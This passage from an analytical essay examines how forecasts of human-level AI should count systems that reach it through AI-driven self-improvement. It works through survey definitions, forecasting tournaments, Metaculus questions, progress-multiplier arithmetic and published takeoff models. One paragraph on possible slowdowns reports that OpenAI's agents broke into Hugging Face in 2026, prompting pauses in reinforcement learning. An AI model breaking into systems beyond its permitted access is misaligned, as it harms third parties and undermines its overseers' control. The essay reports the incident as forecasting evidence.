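Backdating also requires a rule for when two systems count as the same one. If a model's descendants count as the same system, then Claude Opus 4 was human-level AI in 2025, provided that some distant successor reaches human level. The same rule could move the date back to the compilers of the 1950s, through the software that helped to build Opus 4. If only a single continuously running system counts, the date depends on an engineering detail, whether a company updates its model in place or trains a new one. Forecasters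 would do better to predict separately when people will first switch on a system that could reach human level without further human research.

### Hard cases

| Case | Any route | Built by people | Backdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created in 2095, reaches human level in 2099 | Counts from 2099 | Doesn't count | Counts from 2095 |
| Created in 2095, reaches human level in 2101 | Doesn't count by 2100 | Doesn't count | Counts from 2095, though nobody knows this until 2101 |
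| Created in 2070, goes from below to far above human level in a few days in 2080 | Counts from 2080 | Doesn't count | Counts from 2070 |
| Reaches human level in 2060 after people and AI each did half the work | Counts from 2060 | Depends on the cut-off | Depends on which version came first |

Every deadline has a cutoff that may seem arbitrary, and this one counts a system that arrives in 2099 but not one that arrives in 2101. A forecast that gives the full distribution of arrival times still includes the later system, in its probability for 2101. Backdating arrival to the system's creation would include it in the probability for 2100, but nobody could score that forecast when 2100 arrived. Backdating changes the probability little if systems improve quickly. If every system takes four years to reach human level after its creation, the backdated probability for 2100 equals the any-route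 probability for 2104. If the any-route probability rises by one percentage point a year, backdating adds four points.

The definition of human-level AI has to say "matches or exceeds" to include the system that passes human level within days. If the term meant a system about as capable as a person, this one might qualify for only a few hours, or never. It could still be worse than people at teaching when it was already far better at everything else, and once it overtook them at teaching, it would be superhuman.

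Such a system could also escape notice. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' announcement of its 2023 survey objected that AI could kill everyone before anyone had observed it doing every task or job. That is a reason to forecast dangerous abilities separately. It also shows a weakness in questions that depend on a public announcement, since a system may reach human level long before anyone announces it, or may never be announced at all.

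Projects shared between people and AI are the hardest case, because "half the work" has no settled meaning. AI will write most of the code for Anthropic's next model, but people will lead most of the research, so whether AI does half the work depends on which of these is counted.

Asking what would have happened without each contributor doesn't settle how much credit AI should get either. Suppose people alone would have taken ten years, AI alone would never have finished, and together they took five. AI then halved the time, but the work couldn't have been finished without people, and no single percentage can express both facts.

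Anyone who uses the built-by-people rule therefore has to choose a cut-off, such as AI doing less than 10% of the research, and the forecast will depend on that choice. A ban on all AI help would probably exclude every model the leading companies release from now on, because some of their research staff already delegate all their coding to AI, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The forecast probability would then be close to zero, even for someone who expected human-level AI within five years.

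### What it costs to leave out self-improvement

Suppose there is a 40% chance that the self-improvement route reaches human level first, a 30% chance that the direct route does, and a 30% chance that neither does by 2100. The probability of human-level AI by 2100 is then 70%, but a forecaster who counts only systems that people built gets 30%. If she reports 30% as her forecast of human-level AI, her readers will think it is unlikely this century, although she believes it is more likely than not.

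The 30% also understates the chance that people could reach human level by themselves. In some of the futures where self-improvement gets there first, human researchers would have succeeded a few years later, still before 2100. If that is true in half of them, people working without AI help would reach human level by 2100 in 50% of futures. This combines the 30% where they get there first with the 20% where AI gets there before them. The forecaster can therefore defend a figure of 30% for people building human-level AI first, 50% for people being able to build it unaided, and 70% for it existing by 2100. She can't add the 50% to the 40% for self-improvement, because she would count the overlapping 20% twice.

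The probability that people build human-level AI first can fall even as human-level AI becomes more likely, which would mislead anyone who followed only that figure. Suppose AI becomes much better at AI research, so that the self-improvement route comes first in 60% of futures, the direct route in 20%, and neither in 20%. The probability of human-level AI by 2100 has then risen from 70% to 80%, but the probability that people build it first has fallen from 30% to 20%.

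Backdating has the opposite effect. If the original forecast is 70%, and 5 of the remaining 30 percentage points are futures in which a system that reaches human level after 2100 is already running by then, the forecast rises to 75%.

### AI Impacts' surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 1,714 of them about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They defined this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

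The definition implies the any-route rule because "unaided" means only that the machines do the tasks without human help, and nothing in the definition restricts who made them. A system that jumps far above human level also qualifies. The standard is stricter than matching humans in virtually all cognitive domains, because it covers every task and requires machines to be cheaper as well as better.

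Defining a milestone by feasibility can come close to backdating it. For 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, Grace and colleagues called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it within a year, so a task could count as feasible up to a year before any machine can do it. If respondents applied the same standard to HLMI, they would count a weaker system once it was less than a year from human level.

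They also told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", as Müller and Bostrom had in their survey. The answers are therefore conditional probabilities. If someone gives 80% by 2100 on this assumption, and thinks there is a 10% chance of a disruption that would delay HLMI past 2100, their unconditional probability is 72%.

The condition doesn't rule out AI research by AI, but it could lead respondents to picture human scientists doing the work. It is also unclear whether the condition would be met if AI systems took over most research and human scientists stopped doing it. Human scientific activity would have ended, but perhaps not through a "negative" disruption.

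AI Impacts does ask about self-improvement, but mostly as something that follows HLMI. The survey describes the argument that, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent thought this argument about as likely to be right as wrong. Asked about the world after HLMI, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress two years later and an 80% chance thirty years later. But the feedback argument, like Good's, could apply before machines reach human level at everything else.

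The respondents' other answers are mixed on whether AI could do AI research early enough to affect the date of HLMI. They gave AI an even chance of being able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper within 19 years, about five years earlier than for HLMI. That would leave some time for it to do so. But when Grace and colleagues asked for an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, computing and mathematical jobs were the most common type of answer. If those jobs include AI research, there would be little or no such time.

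The survey is also less informative about 2100 than it looks. Each respondent gives either the years by which HLMI would reach three fixed probabilities or the probabilities that it will arrive by three fixed years. Those years are usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so the furthest in 2023 was 2073. Grace and colleagues then fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's answers and average the curves. A gamma distribution always rises to 100% eventually, so it can't represent the view that HLMI has a 20% chance of never arriving.

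The latest survey dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, the date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey. The survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less. These researchers see most closely how much AI contributes to AI research. Almost all of the progress in AI-run research described earlier happened after the survey.

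### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts asks other respondents about the "full automation of labor", the point when, for any occupation, "machines could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Their answers are decades apart from the answers about HLMI, even though the two milestones sound nearly the same. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do every occupation.

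| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the 2016 figure for occupations as 122 years ahead. In 2023, human-level AI by 2100 looked very likely based on the question about tasks, but had less than an even chance based on the question about occupations. Even in the latest survey, the occupations answer gives only slightly more than 50% by 2100.

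Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. Only the question on tasks includes the instruction about scientific activity, so people answering about occupations might have allowed for wars or other disruptions. Those people also first considered particular jobs, including truck driver, surgeon and AI researcher, which may have made full automation seem further away. They may have thought more about physical work, or imagined employers actually replacing everyone, although the instructions said to consider only feasibility. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggested that respondents might expect people to bar AI from at least one job. That could explain the gap only if respondents ignored the instruction to consider only feasibility.

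The instruction is easy to overlook. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the question told respondents to disregard deployment. If professional analysts can misread the question in a published paper, some respondents probably misread it in the middle of a long survey.

The form of the answer also affects the forecast, even when the definition is the same. In 2023, people who named a year for each probability put the 50% date for HLMI 17 years ahead, while those who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years ahead. AI Impacts combines the two forms with equal weight because it doesn't know which is more accurate.

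Small differences in a definition can also change which AI systems count. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, defined human-level machine intelligence as machines being "collectively" able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. A thousand specialised programs could meet that standard even if none of them were individually at human level. Under this definition, as in the HLMI question, it doesn't matter who built the machines.

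### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel and tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In April and May 2026 it asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Under its definition, a commercially available system counts as AGI only if it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

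The panel's question implies the any-route rule, with added conditions on availability and price. A system that raised itself to human level would count, but only once customers could buy it at the required price. If a company kept such a system for its own use from 2099 until 2101, it would not count before 2100. A system that improved itself by using far more computing power might also be too expensive to count for years.

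In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% probability that the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 50% chance by 2050 applies only to the 80% of futures in which the panel agrees before 2100, so the overall probability by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the overall probability reaches 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate, because multiplying the medians of two questions doesn't necessarily give the median of the forecasters' own combined answers.

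A forecast of what panellists will agree on also differs from a forecast of what will be true. An expert who thinks AGI will arrive in 2050, but that most of the panel will take five years to accept it, should forecast agreement in 2055. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* originally reported answers of this kind as probabilities of the events themselves, and the institute corrected the text after readers pointed out the error.

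The institute's earlier tournament, in 2022, used different tests. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes one question about whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave a 20.5% chance by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100, while the median expert gave 45.5% and 85%. Bostrom would decide what counted as AGI, so the question did not exclude a system that had improved itself.

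Forecasters also predicted when the first "unified" AI system to meet four conditions would be "trained, tested, and publicly known of". The system had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn an old Atari game within 100 hours of play. The median superforecaster said 2060 and the median expert said 2046. This was also an any-route question, because it didn't matter who or what trained the system. But a system could meet all four conditions without being able to manage a year-long project.

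A survey after the tournament produced much lower figures. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that could fully substitute for human labour, or that caused a comparably large transformation. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070. Yet the superforecasters who answered both questions had given Bostrom's affirmation a 21% chance by 2050. An event can't be less likely to happen by a later deadline, so they must have either thought these were different events or not compared their answers.

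The follow-up survey's own results were inconsistent. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed with the statement that AGI will arise within 50 years, meaning by the end of 2072. Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. The two extra years can't account for much of these differences. The follow-up had no rewards for accuracy and no discussion between forecasters, so its answers probably deserve less weight than those from the tournament.

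Superforecasters' estimates for 2100 have changed less than those for mid-century. Their probability of human-level AI by 2100 was about 75% in the 2022 tournament and 80% in the 2026 panel, while their probability for around 2050 roughly doubled, from 20.5% to 40%. The comparison is imprecise because the people and definitions differ. But one would expect these changes if the last four years had persuaded forecasters that AI will come sooner, without much changing their minds about whether it will come this century.

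### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make and update forecasts. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) quotes its best-known AGI question, which is when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". This wording again most naturally implies the any-route rule, since an AI can devise another AI. But it fits poorly with a system that was weak at release and became general later, because the system was not yet general when its makers devised it. Secret systems also don't count until someone reveals them, because the announcement must be public.

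Metaculus has another question about "weakly general" AI with easier conditions. According to Hadshar, the tournament's conditions are harder than the weak version's but include only some of the strong version's requirements. When the tournament ended in October 2022, the Metaculus forecasts were 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for strong AGI. In Metaculus's July 2026 list of AGI questions, the weak forecast had hardly moved, at August 2028, while the strong one was eight years earlier, at October 2032. Sarma and colleagues note that dates have come much closer even for Metaculus questions that require robotics, which goes beyond the cognitive domains in the usual definition of human-level AI.

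Forecasts for 2032 and 2042 imply a high probability by 2100, but we can't infer from them how high it is. A forecaster who gives 50% by 2032 might give 95% by 2100, or only 75% if she thinks current methods will either succeed soon or fail altogether.

### Whether forecasters had self-improvement in mind

Respondents to all these questions can count systems that improved themselves, but none of the wording quoted above includes an instruction to consider that possibility. They may have considered it anyway, since Metaculus forecasters can use any argument and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey separately asked what might enable or block AGI by 2040.

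There is some evidence that the 2022 tournament's forecasters gave little attention to self-improvement from below human level. Each team wrote up its members' main arguments. In Hadshar's summary of them, the reasons for expecting AI sooner include impressive recent progress, wars that lead to an arms race, and help from quantum computing or other new technology. Her list doesn't include AI systems doing AI research, though the teams did consider the possibility that we live in a simulation where nobody can build AGI.

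In October 2026, the website Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers separately about AGI and recursive self-improvement. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% (23 people) thought AGI already existed and 26.2% (27 people) thought recursive self-improvement did. The poll's definition of self-improvement allowed for a little human involvement. If everyone answered both questions, at least four people thought self-improvement had arrived but AGI had not. The sample is too small to show what researchers in general think, but a poll that asked only about AGI would have missed this view.

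A survey could test whether the omission matters. AI Impacts already gives different wordings to random groups of respondents, so it could add a sentence for half of them: "Include systems that reach this level through research done by AI." If both groups gave the same dates, most respondents were probably either counting such systems already or thought they made no difference. If the group that saw the added sentence gave earlier dates, the standard wording had led some respondents to leave such systems out.

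Identical answers would still be hard to interpret, because people's overall forecasts may not depend much on the reasons they give. Muehlhauser found that when he changed someone's mind about one part of their reasoning on AI timelines, their overall estimate rarely moved. He suspected that the parts they had discussed played no real role in the estimate, and that the same might be true of his own forecasts.

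## How self-improvement shifts the probabilities up to 2100

To decide how far to move her dates, a forecaster who counts systems that improved themselves needs to estimate how long the remaining work would take humans alone and how much AI help speeds it up (the progress multiplier). Together these estimates give the calendar time until human-level AI. AI help that hardly changes an early date can move a late one by decades, because a late date leaves more work to speed up.

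### From work to calendar time

If the multiplier were constant, the forecaster could divide the total work by it. But it should rise as AI improves, so she has to split the work into small pieces, divide each by the multiplier at that stage, and add up the results.

Suppose that in 2026 human researchers working alone would need another 20 years, and that the multiplier rises evenly from 1 at the start of this work to 3 at the end. The first year's worth of work then takes a little over 11 months, a year's worth from the middle takes six months, and the last takes about four. All 20 add up to 11 years. With very small pieces, the sum becomes

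T = W × ln(M) / (M − 1)

where W is the human-only work remaining, M is the final multiplier and T is the calendar time. When M is 3, T is about 55% of W. The average multiplier over the work is 2, so one might expect the time to halve. It falls by less because research spends longer in the early stages, when AI helps least. The first half of the calendar time covers only 37% of the work.

Nobody knows how much work remains, so the forecaster needs a range. Suppose she sees a 10% chance that people alone would need 5 years or less to finish it, a 50% chance that they would need 20 or less, and a 10% chance that they would need more than 100.

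| Percentile | Human-only work | Date without AI help | Date with AI help | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 5 years | 2031 | 2029 | 2 |
| 50th | 20 years | 2046 | 2037 | 9 |
| 90th | 100 years | 2126 | 2081 | 45 |

Every span shrinks by the same proportion, so the longest span shrinks by the most years. The early date comes only two years earlier, but the 90th percentile comes 45 years earlier, moving from the next century into this one.

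To get probabilities for particular dates, she has to fill in the rest of the distribution. One simple choice is a bell curve for the logarithm of the work remaining, with its width on each side of the median set to fit her three percentiles.

| Human-level AI by | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 7% | 18% |
| 2040 | 37% | 58% |
| 2050 | 56% | 73% |
| 2075 | 76% | 88% |
| 2100 | 85% | 94% |

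The probability of reaching human-level AI by 2040 rises the most. The probability for 2100 rises less because human-level AI would probably arrive by then even without AI help. That help changes whether it arrives by 2100 only if people alone would need between 74 and 135 years to build it.

The shift at 2100 is larger for someone who starts out more pessimistic. Suppose a forecaster gives human researchers alone a 50% chance of reaching human-level AI by 2100, so her median for the remaining work is 74 years, and her uncertainty is the same in proportion to that median. The same AI help then raises her probability from 50% to about 68%.

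### How strong the help is, and when it comes

A multiplier of 3 is a substantial assumption, because by the bottleneck formula AI would have to take over at least two-thirds of the researchers' work. In METR's pilot survey, as Cunningham and colleagues report, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. These answers count against a multiplier of 3 in the five-year case, which ends in 2029, but matter much less for the 100-year case, where AI has until 2081 to become that useful.

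Other estimates are far higher. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calculates that progress could become ten times faster within about 18 months of AI taking over all AI research, if returns to research stay at their estimated historical level and no other bottleneck appears. With a final multiplier of 10, the 100 years of work would take 26 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, put the multiplier at 5 when AI surpasses the best human coders and 25 when it surpasses the best human AI researchers. Work between these milestones that would typically take humans alone about four years then takes roughly four months. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique of these forecasts, calls the work forthright and thorough but warns against taking its conclusions too seriously.

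The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes experts as divided over how much automation will speed up AI research. One obstacle it mentions is that researchers can take a long time to find out whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. In the example, any final multiplier above about 1.8 puts the 90th percentile before 2100, so a forecaster can reach that result without settling the dispute.

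The timing of the help matters as much as its final strength. If the multiplier stays at 1 for the first nine-tenths of the work and rises to 3 over the last tenth, the three dates are 2031, 2045 and 2121, almost the same as with no help.

A programming error shows how sensitive such forecasts are to the way progress speeds up between the start and the end. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, predicted when AI would be able to do all the coding at a leading AI company. They measured the remaining work in "2024-months", the progress the field made in a month at its 2024 pace, and had their simulation speed up as more of the work was completed. For a speed multiplier rising from 1.1 to 8.5, they intended a halfway value of 1.87, but their code produced 3.06. The error left the starting and final speeds unchanged, yet it moved the median date by about nine months in a forecast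 covering only a few years.

The multiplier also has to apply to everything that produces progress. Twenty years of human-only progress would normally include 20 years of new chips and larger data centres, and an AI that finds better algorithms doesn't necessarily build factories faster. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that algorithms and computing power each accounted for half of AI progress in 2024. If that split continued and AI help tripled only the algorithmic half, overall progress would double rather than triple. The dates in the example would then be 2029, 2040 and 2095, putting the 90th percentile only five years before 2100.

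AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) corrects a related mistake in that earlier forecast. The old model implicitly assumed that if AI permanently doubled research effort, software would permanently improve twice as fast. But ideas get harder to find, so the pace of improvement may not stay doubled.

### When harder problems get less help

In the example, AI helps equally in every future. But whatever makes human-level AI hard to reach may also make AI less useful in reaching it.

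Models now learn mathematics and coding partly by making attempts that a computer can check. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* contrasts this with fields such as biology, where feedback from the real world can be slower, noisier or more expensive. If the skills that AI still lacks depend on slow feedback, human researchers will make slow progress on them, and AI can't speed that progress up much.

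If the multiplier in the 100-year case reaches only 1.5 for this reason, the work takes 81 years and ends in about 2107, so the 90th percentile is still after 2100. If other hard cases get equally weak help, the probability of human-level AI by 2100 is about 89%, rather than the 94% when every case gets the full multiplier. This removes about half of the gain in probability by 2100, but the median is still 2037.

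If the multiplier differs between futures, converting three percentiles one at a time can give the wrong answer, because a harder problem may be solved before an easier one. A 40-year problem with a final multiplier of 3 takes 22 years, while a 30-year problem with a final multiplier of 1.2 takes 27. The forecaster should instead simulate many futures, draw the difficulty and the multiplier together for each one, and sort the resulting dates.

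The AI Futures Project's model includes a correlation of this kind. In its simulations, futures where AI takes over coding early also tend to have faster progress afterwards, partly because some of the same factors determine both. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, isn't sure this is right. He suspects that if AI takes much longer to reach the important thresholds, progress could be extremely fast afterwards, because companies will have accumulated vast amounts of computing power by then.

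By Kokotajlo's reasoning, AI might speed up research most in the hardest cases, but late. Suppose AI contributes nothing to the first 60 years of the 100-year case and then makes research ten times faster. The remaining 40 years of work take four, and human-level AI arrives in 2090. Which correlation is more plausible depends on why the problem is hard. Kokotajlo's argument is stronger if the obstacle is a shortage of computing power than if it is slow feedback from the world, which extra computing power doesn't do much to speed up.

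### Futures that no multiplier can reach

Human-level AI may never be built, however fast research goes. A war could permanently end the industry that makes advanced chips, or governments could agree on a ban that lasts. Suppose there is a 15% chance that something research can't fix blocks human-level AI for good, and that the earlier percentiles describe only the other 85% of futures.

The probability by 2100 is then 72% without AI help and 80% with it. The median still moves from about 2052 to about 2041, but the 90th percentile no longer has a date, because the total probability never exceeds 85%. If AI also helps less with the hardest problems, as in the previous example, the probability by 2100 rises only from 72% to 75%. Self-improvement could therefore bring the median forward by a decade but hardly change the probability by 2100.

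A chance that the remaining work is extremely long can affect a forecast up to 2100 almost as much as a chance of a permanent obstacle. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long humans alone would take to get from an AI that is vastly better than people at AI research to one that is vastly better at every cognitive task. Their 80% range was 2.4 years to a million years. They expected AI to multiply the pace of research by 250 at the start of this stretch and by 2,000 at the end, but their 90th-percentile date for finishing it was still after 2100. Even at 2,000 times the human pace, a million years of work takes 500 years. Their estimate concerns superintelligence, but the same arithmetic applies below human level.

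The blocked share may include futures in which people would never find some necessary idea by themselves, but AI systems, or people working with them, would. The multiplier can't represent this, because dividing an infinite wait by 3 leaves an infinite wait, so the forecaster has to estimate these futures separately. If they make up 5 of the blocked share's 15 percentage points, and AI supplies the missing idea in time in two-fifths of them, the forecast for 2100 rises by two percentage points.

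Two-fifths may be too high. Genewein and colleagues discuss an "Abstraction Barrier", the hypothesis that AI systems trained mainly on human work may not get beyond human concepts. They consider it a possible obstacle between human-level AI and superintelligence, so it needn't stop a system from reaching human level. But it is a reason to doubt that AI would find an idea that people never could.

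### Counting AI help twice, or leaving it out

Researchers have been using AI for several years, so nobody can observe human-only progress any more. A forecaster who extrapolates a recent trend and then applies the full multiplier for AI's help counts some of that help twice.

*Timelines Forecast* recognizes that the current pace of progress already includes some help from AI. Nikola Jurkovic guessed that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress between 3% and 30% faster. Suppose AI help makes current progress 30% faster, and a forecaster extrapolates from this pace that human-level AI is 20 years away. People working alone would need 26 years. If AI help grows until progress is 3 times as fast as it would be with people alone, progress is then only 2.3 times as fast as the trend, and the work takes about 13 years. Human-level AI arrives in 2039. If the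 forecaster applied the full multiplier to the trend, she would get 2037 instead.

The error is larger if AI help has to keep growing just to sustain the trend, which Sarma and colleagues point out may be the case. If research gets harder exactly as fast as AI gets more helpful, an extrapolation at a constant pace already includes all the future help, and the 20 years need no adjustment. Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear whether AI research is already facing this kind of slowdown or whether automation will first increase its productivity dramatically.

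A trend that has recently steepened doesn't prove that AI is helping, either. In the AI Futures Project's post, Kokotajlo suggests that benchmark gains have been faster since 2024 because companies rapidly expanded reinforcement learning. They can't keep expanding it at the same rate once it takes up most of their training compute. Someone who attributes the whole speed-up to AI improving AI, and assumes it will continue, could forecast dates that are much too early.

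Extrapolating human-only progress to 2100 would underestimate progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's total cognitive labour grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Suppose AI adds the equivalent of 1% to the human research workforce today, and this contribution triples every year. It would reach 81% of today's human workforce after four years and 243% after five, while growth of 5% a year would add only 28% to the human workforce in five years. The trend from the years when AI contributed 1% would give almost no warning of this increase. Progress would speed up by less than these figures suggest, since research also needs experiments and computing power, but it would be odd to assume that AI will contribute nothing for another 74 years.

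The AI Futures Project uses a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long as it has lasted already, and says it would not confidently extrapolate its own main trend for 30 years. By that rule, a projection to 2100 would need a trend going back to 1952, before AI was a named field. Leaving out AI help also causes the largest errors in long-range forecasts. In the original example, the omission makes the 10th percentile two years too late and the 90th percentile 45 years too late. Double counting AI help is the greater risk in forecasts for the next decade or so, which tend to rely on recent trends.

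### When self-improvement provokes a slowdown

Lifland and Jurkovic assume that neither governments nor AI companies will slow AI down. That assumption simplifies a short-range forecast, but it is hard to justify in a forecast to 2100, particularly because self-improvement could itself prompt a slowdown.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* urges governments to develop ways to constrain an intelligence explosion in advance, because ordinary policymaking would be too slow once it began. Chan and colleagues worry that rapid progress could push decision-makers into hasty measures, including restrictions on AI development that are too broad or impossible to enforce. Public opposition is already affecting the supply of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in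 the first three months of 2026.

AI companies also paused some of their own work in 2026. OpenAI halted some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Anthropic reported in August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. These pauses were short and followed security incidents rather than a measured jump in the speed of research, so they are only weak evidence that acceleration provokes delay. But the same kinds of agents can speed up research and cause such incidents, so companies that automate more of their research may have more reasons to pause.

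A pause delays every later date by the same number of years, but AI help saves more years when more work remains. If a ten-year halt interrupted all three cases in the example, the dates would be 2039, 2047 and 2091. The first two are later than they would be with neither AI help nor a pause, but the third is still 35 years earlier. Even a long pause may therefore affect the probability of human-level AI by 2100 less than the probability by 2040.

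A ban that lasts past 2100, by contrast, adds to the share of blocked futures. With no blocked futures, AI help raised the probability of human-level AI by 2100 from 85% to 94%. If self-improvement also created a 9% chance of such a ban, and the ban was equally likely in every future, the probability would fall back to 85%. If the chance were higher, self-improvement would make human-level AI by 2100 less likely overall. The chance of a ban would probably have to exceed 9% to cancel the gain, because a ban is more likely to arrive before human-level AI when progress is slow, and some of the slowest futures would not have reached human-level AI by 2100 anyway.

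Governments could also restrict only the use of AI in AI research and let human researchers continue. If such a rule took effect immediately and worked perfectly, the dates would return to 2031, 2046 and 2126. If it took effect later, any progress already made with AI's help would remain.

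## Published models that include the feedback, and what they predict

Several forecasters have built the feedback from AI research into explicit models. Most of these models are designed to predict when AI will take over AI research, and include human-level AI only as a rough later milestone, if at all. Their dates are therefore usually earlier than those the same forecasters would give for human-level AI.

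### Davidson's model

In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra used the human brain to estimate how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Her median forecast, which allowed for better algorithms, was 2050. According to the AI Futures Project's review of earlier forecasts, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) sets the training requirement in the same way but adds AI's help with research.

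Davidson splits research on software and hardware into many tasks. He estimates how much effective compute an AI needs to do 20% of them, and how much more it needs to do all of them. As companies train larger models, AI takes over more of the tasks. The extra research effort makes software more efficient, which raises effective compute and lets AI take over still more. This feedback operates before AI can do every research task, so the model directly includes self-improvement from below human level.

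A wide gap delays full automation, but it also gives partial automation more time to speed up research. The bottleneck formula implies that AI that does 20% of the work very fast makes research only 1.25 times as fast, so most of the speedup comes near the end of the gap.

With Davidson's settings, AGI arrives in 2040, ten years before Cotra's median. The two forecasts are for slightly different milestones, so the gap between them isn't due only to the feedback. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and with newer data his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The new data thus moved his date by about as much as the gap between his forecast and Cotra's. GATE, a later model from Epoch AI that also includes the wider economy's effects on AI progress, gives 2034.

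### The *AI 2027* forecasts

The *AI 2027* scenario came with one forecast of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive and another of what would happen afterwards. A company with a superhuman coder could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The system doesn't have to choose which experiments to run, and it can be poor at everything outside AI research.

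Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. The simpler one extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizons. In early 2025 the best model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 15 minutes, and they expected this horizon to double about every 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten years on METR's tasks, while Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough. For the other method, they first estimated when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks. They then added the time needed to close the remaining gaps, such as handling very large codebases and working without tests written by someone else.

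Both methods include help from AI before the superhuman coder exists. Jurkovic guessed that AI able to match the best people on RE-Bench would make algorithmic progress 5% to 60% faster than in 2024. By the time a superhuman coder arrived, he expected algorithmic progress to be 5.5 times as fast as without AI, and Lifland expected it to be 8.5 times as fast.

By a rough calculation, the superhuman coder would arrive a little over a year later without the feedback. Lifland's median estimates for the gaps add up to about 42 months of progress at the 2024 pace. That progress would take about 28 months if the multiplier on algorithmic progress rose from 1.1 to 8.5 along the curve the forecasters intended, and the half of progress that comes from computing power didn't speed up.

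Lifland revised his forecasts a month after publishing them:

| Lifland's forecast of a superhuman coder | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons, April 2025 | August 2027 | October 2025 to 2039 |
| Time horizons, May 2025 | February 2029 | April 2026 to 2052 |
| Benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | December 2028 | December 2025 to after 2050 |
| Benchmarks and gaps, May 2025 | March 2030 | February 2026 to 2095 |

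The largest single change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which added 13 months to the time-horizon median and eight to the other. In the last row, one of the models behind *AI 2027*, which people often cite as an extremely early forecast, gives a 10% chance that the superhuman coder arrives after 2095. That estimate is for a system that only has to be good at coding, and it assumes no catastrophe and no deliberate slowdown.

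For the second forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that training compute then stops growing, so all further progress has to come from software.

| Next milestone | Human-only work since the last milestone (median) | Arrival with AI help (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the best human AI researcher, but faster and in many copies | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | July 2027 |
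| Vastly better than the best human AI researcher | 19 years | November 2027 |
| Vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | 95 years | April 2028 |

The medians add up to 118 years of human work, which takes 13 months with AI help. Human-level AI is not one of the milestones, but it must arrive by the last of them. It could come soon after July 2027 if a system that excels at research quickly learns everything else, or far later, even after 2100, if the missing skills account for much of the 95 years.

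### titotal's critique and the replacement model

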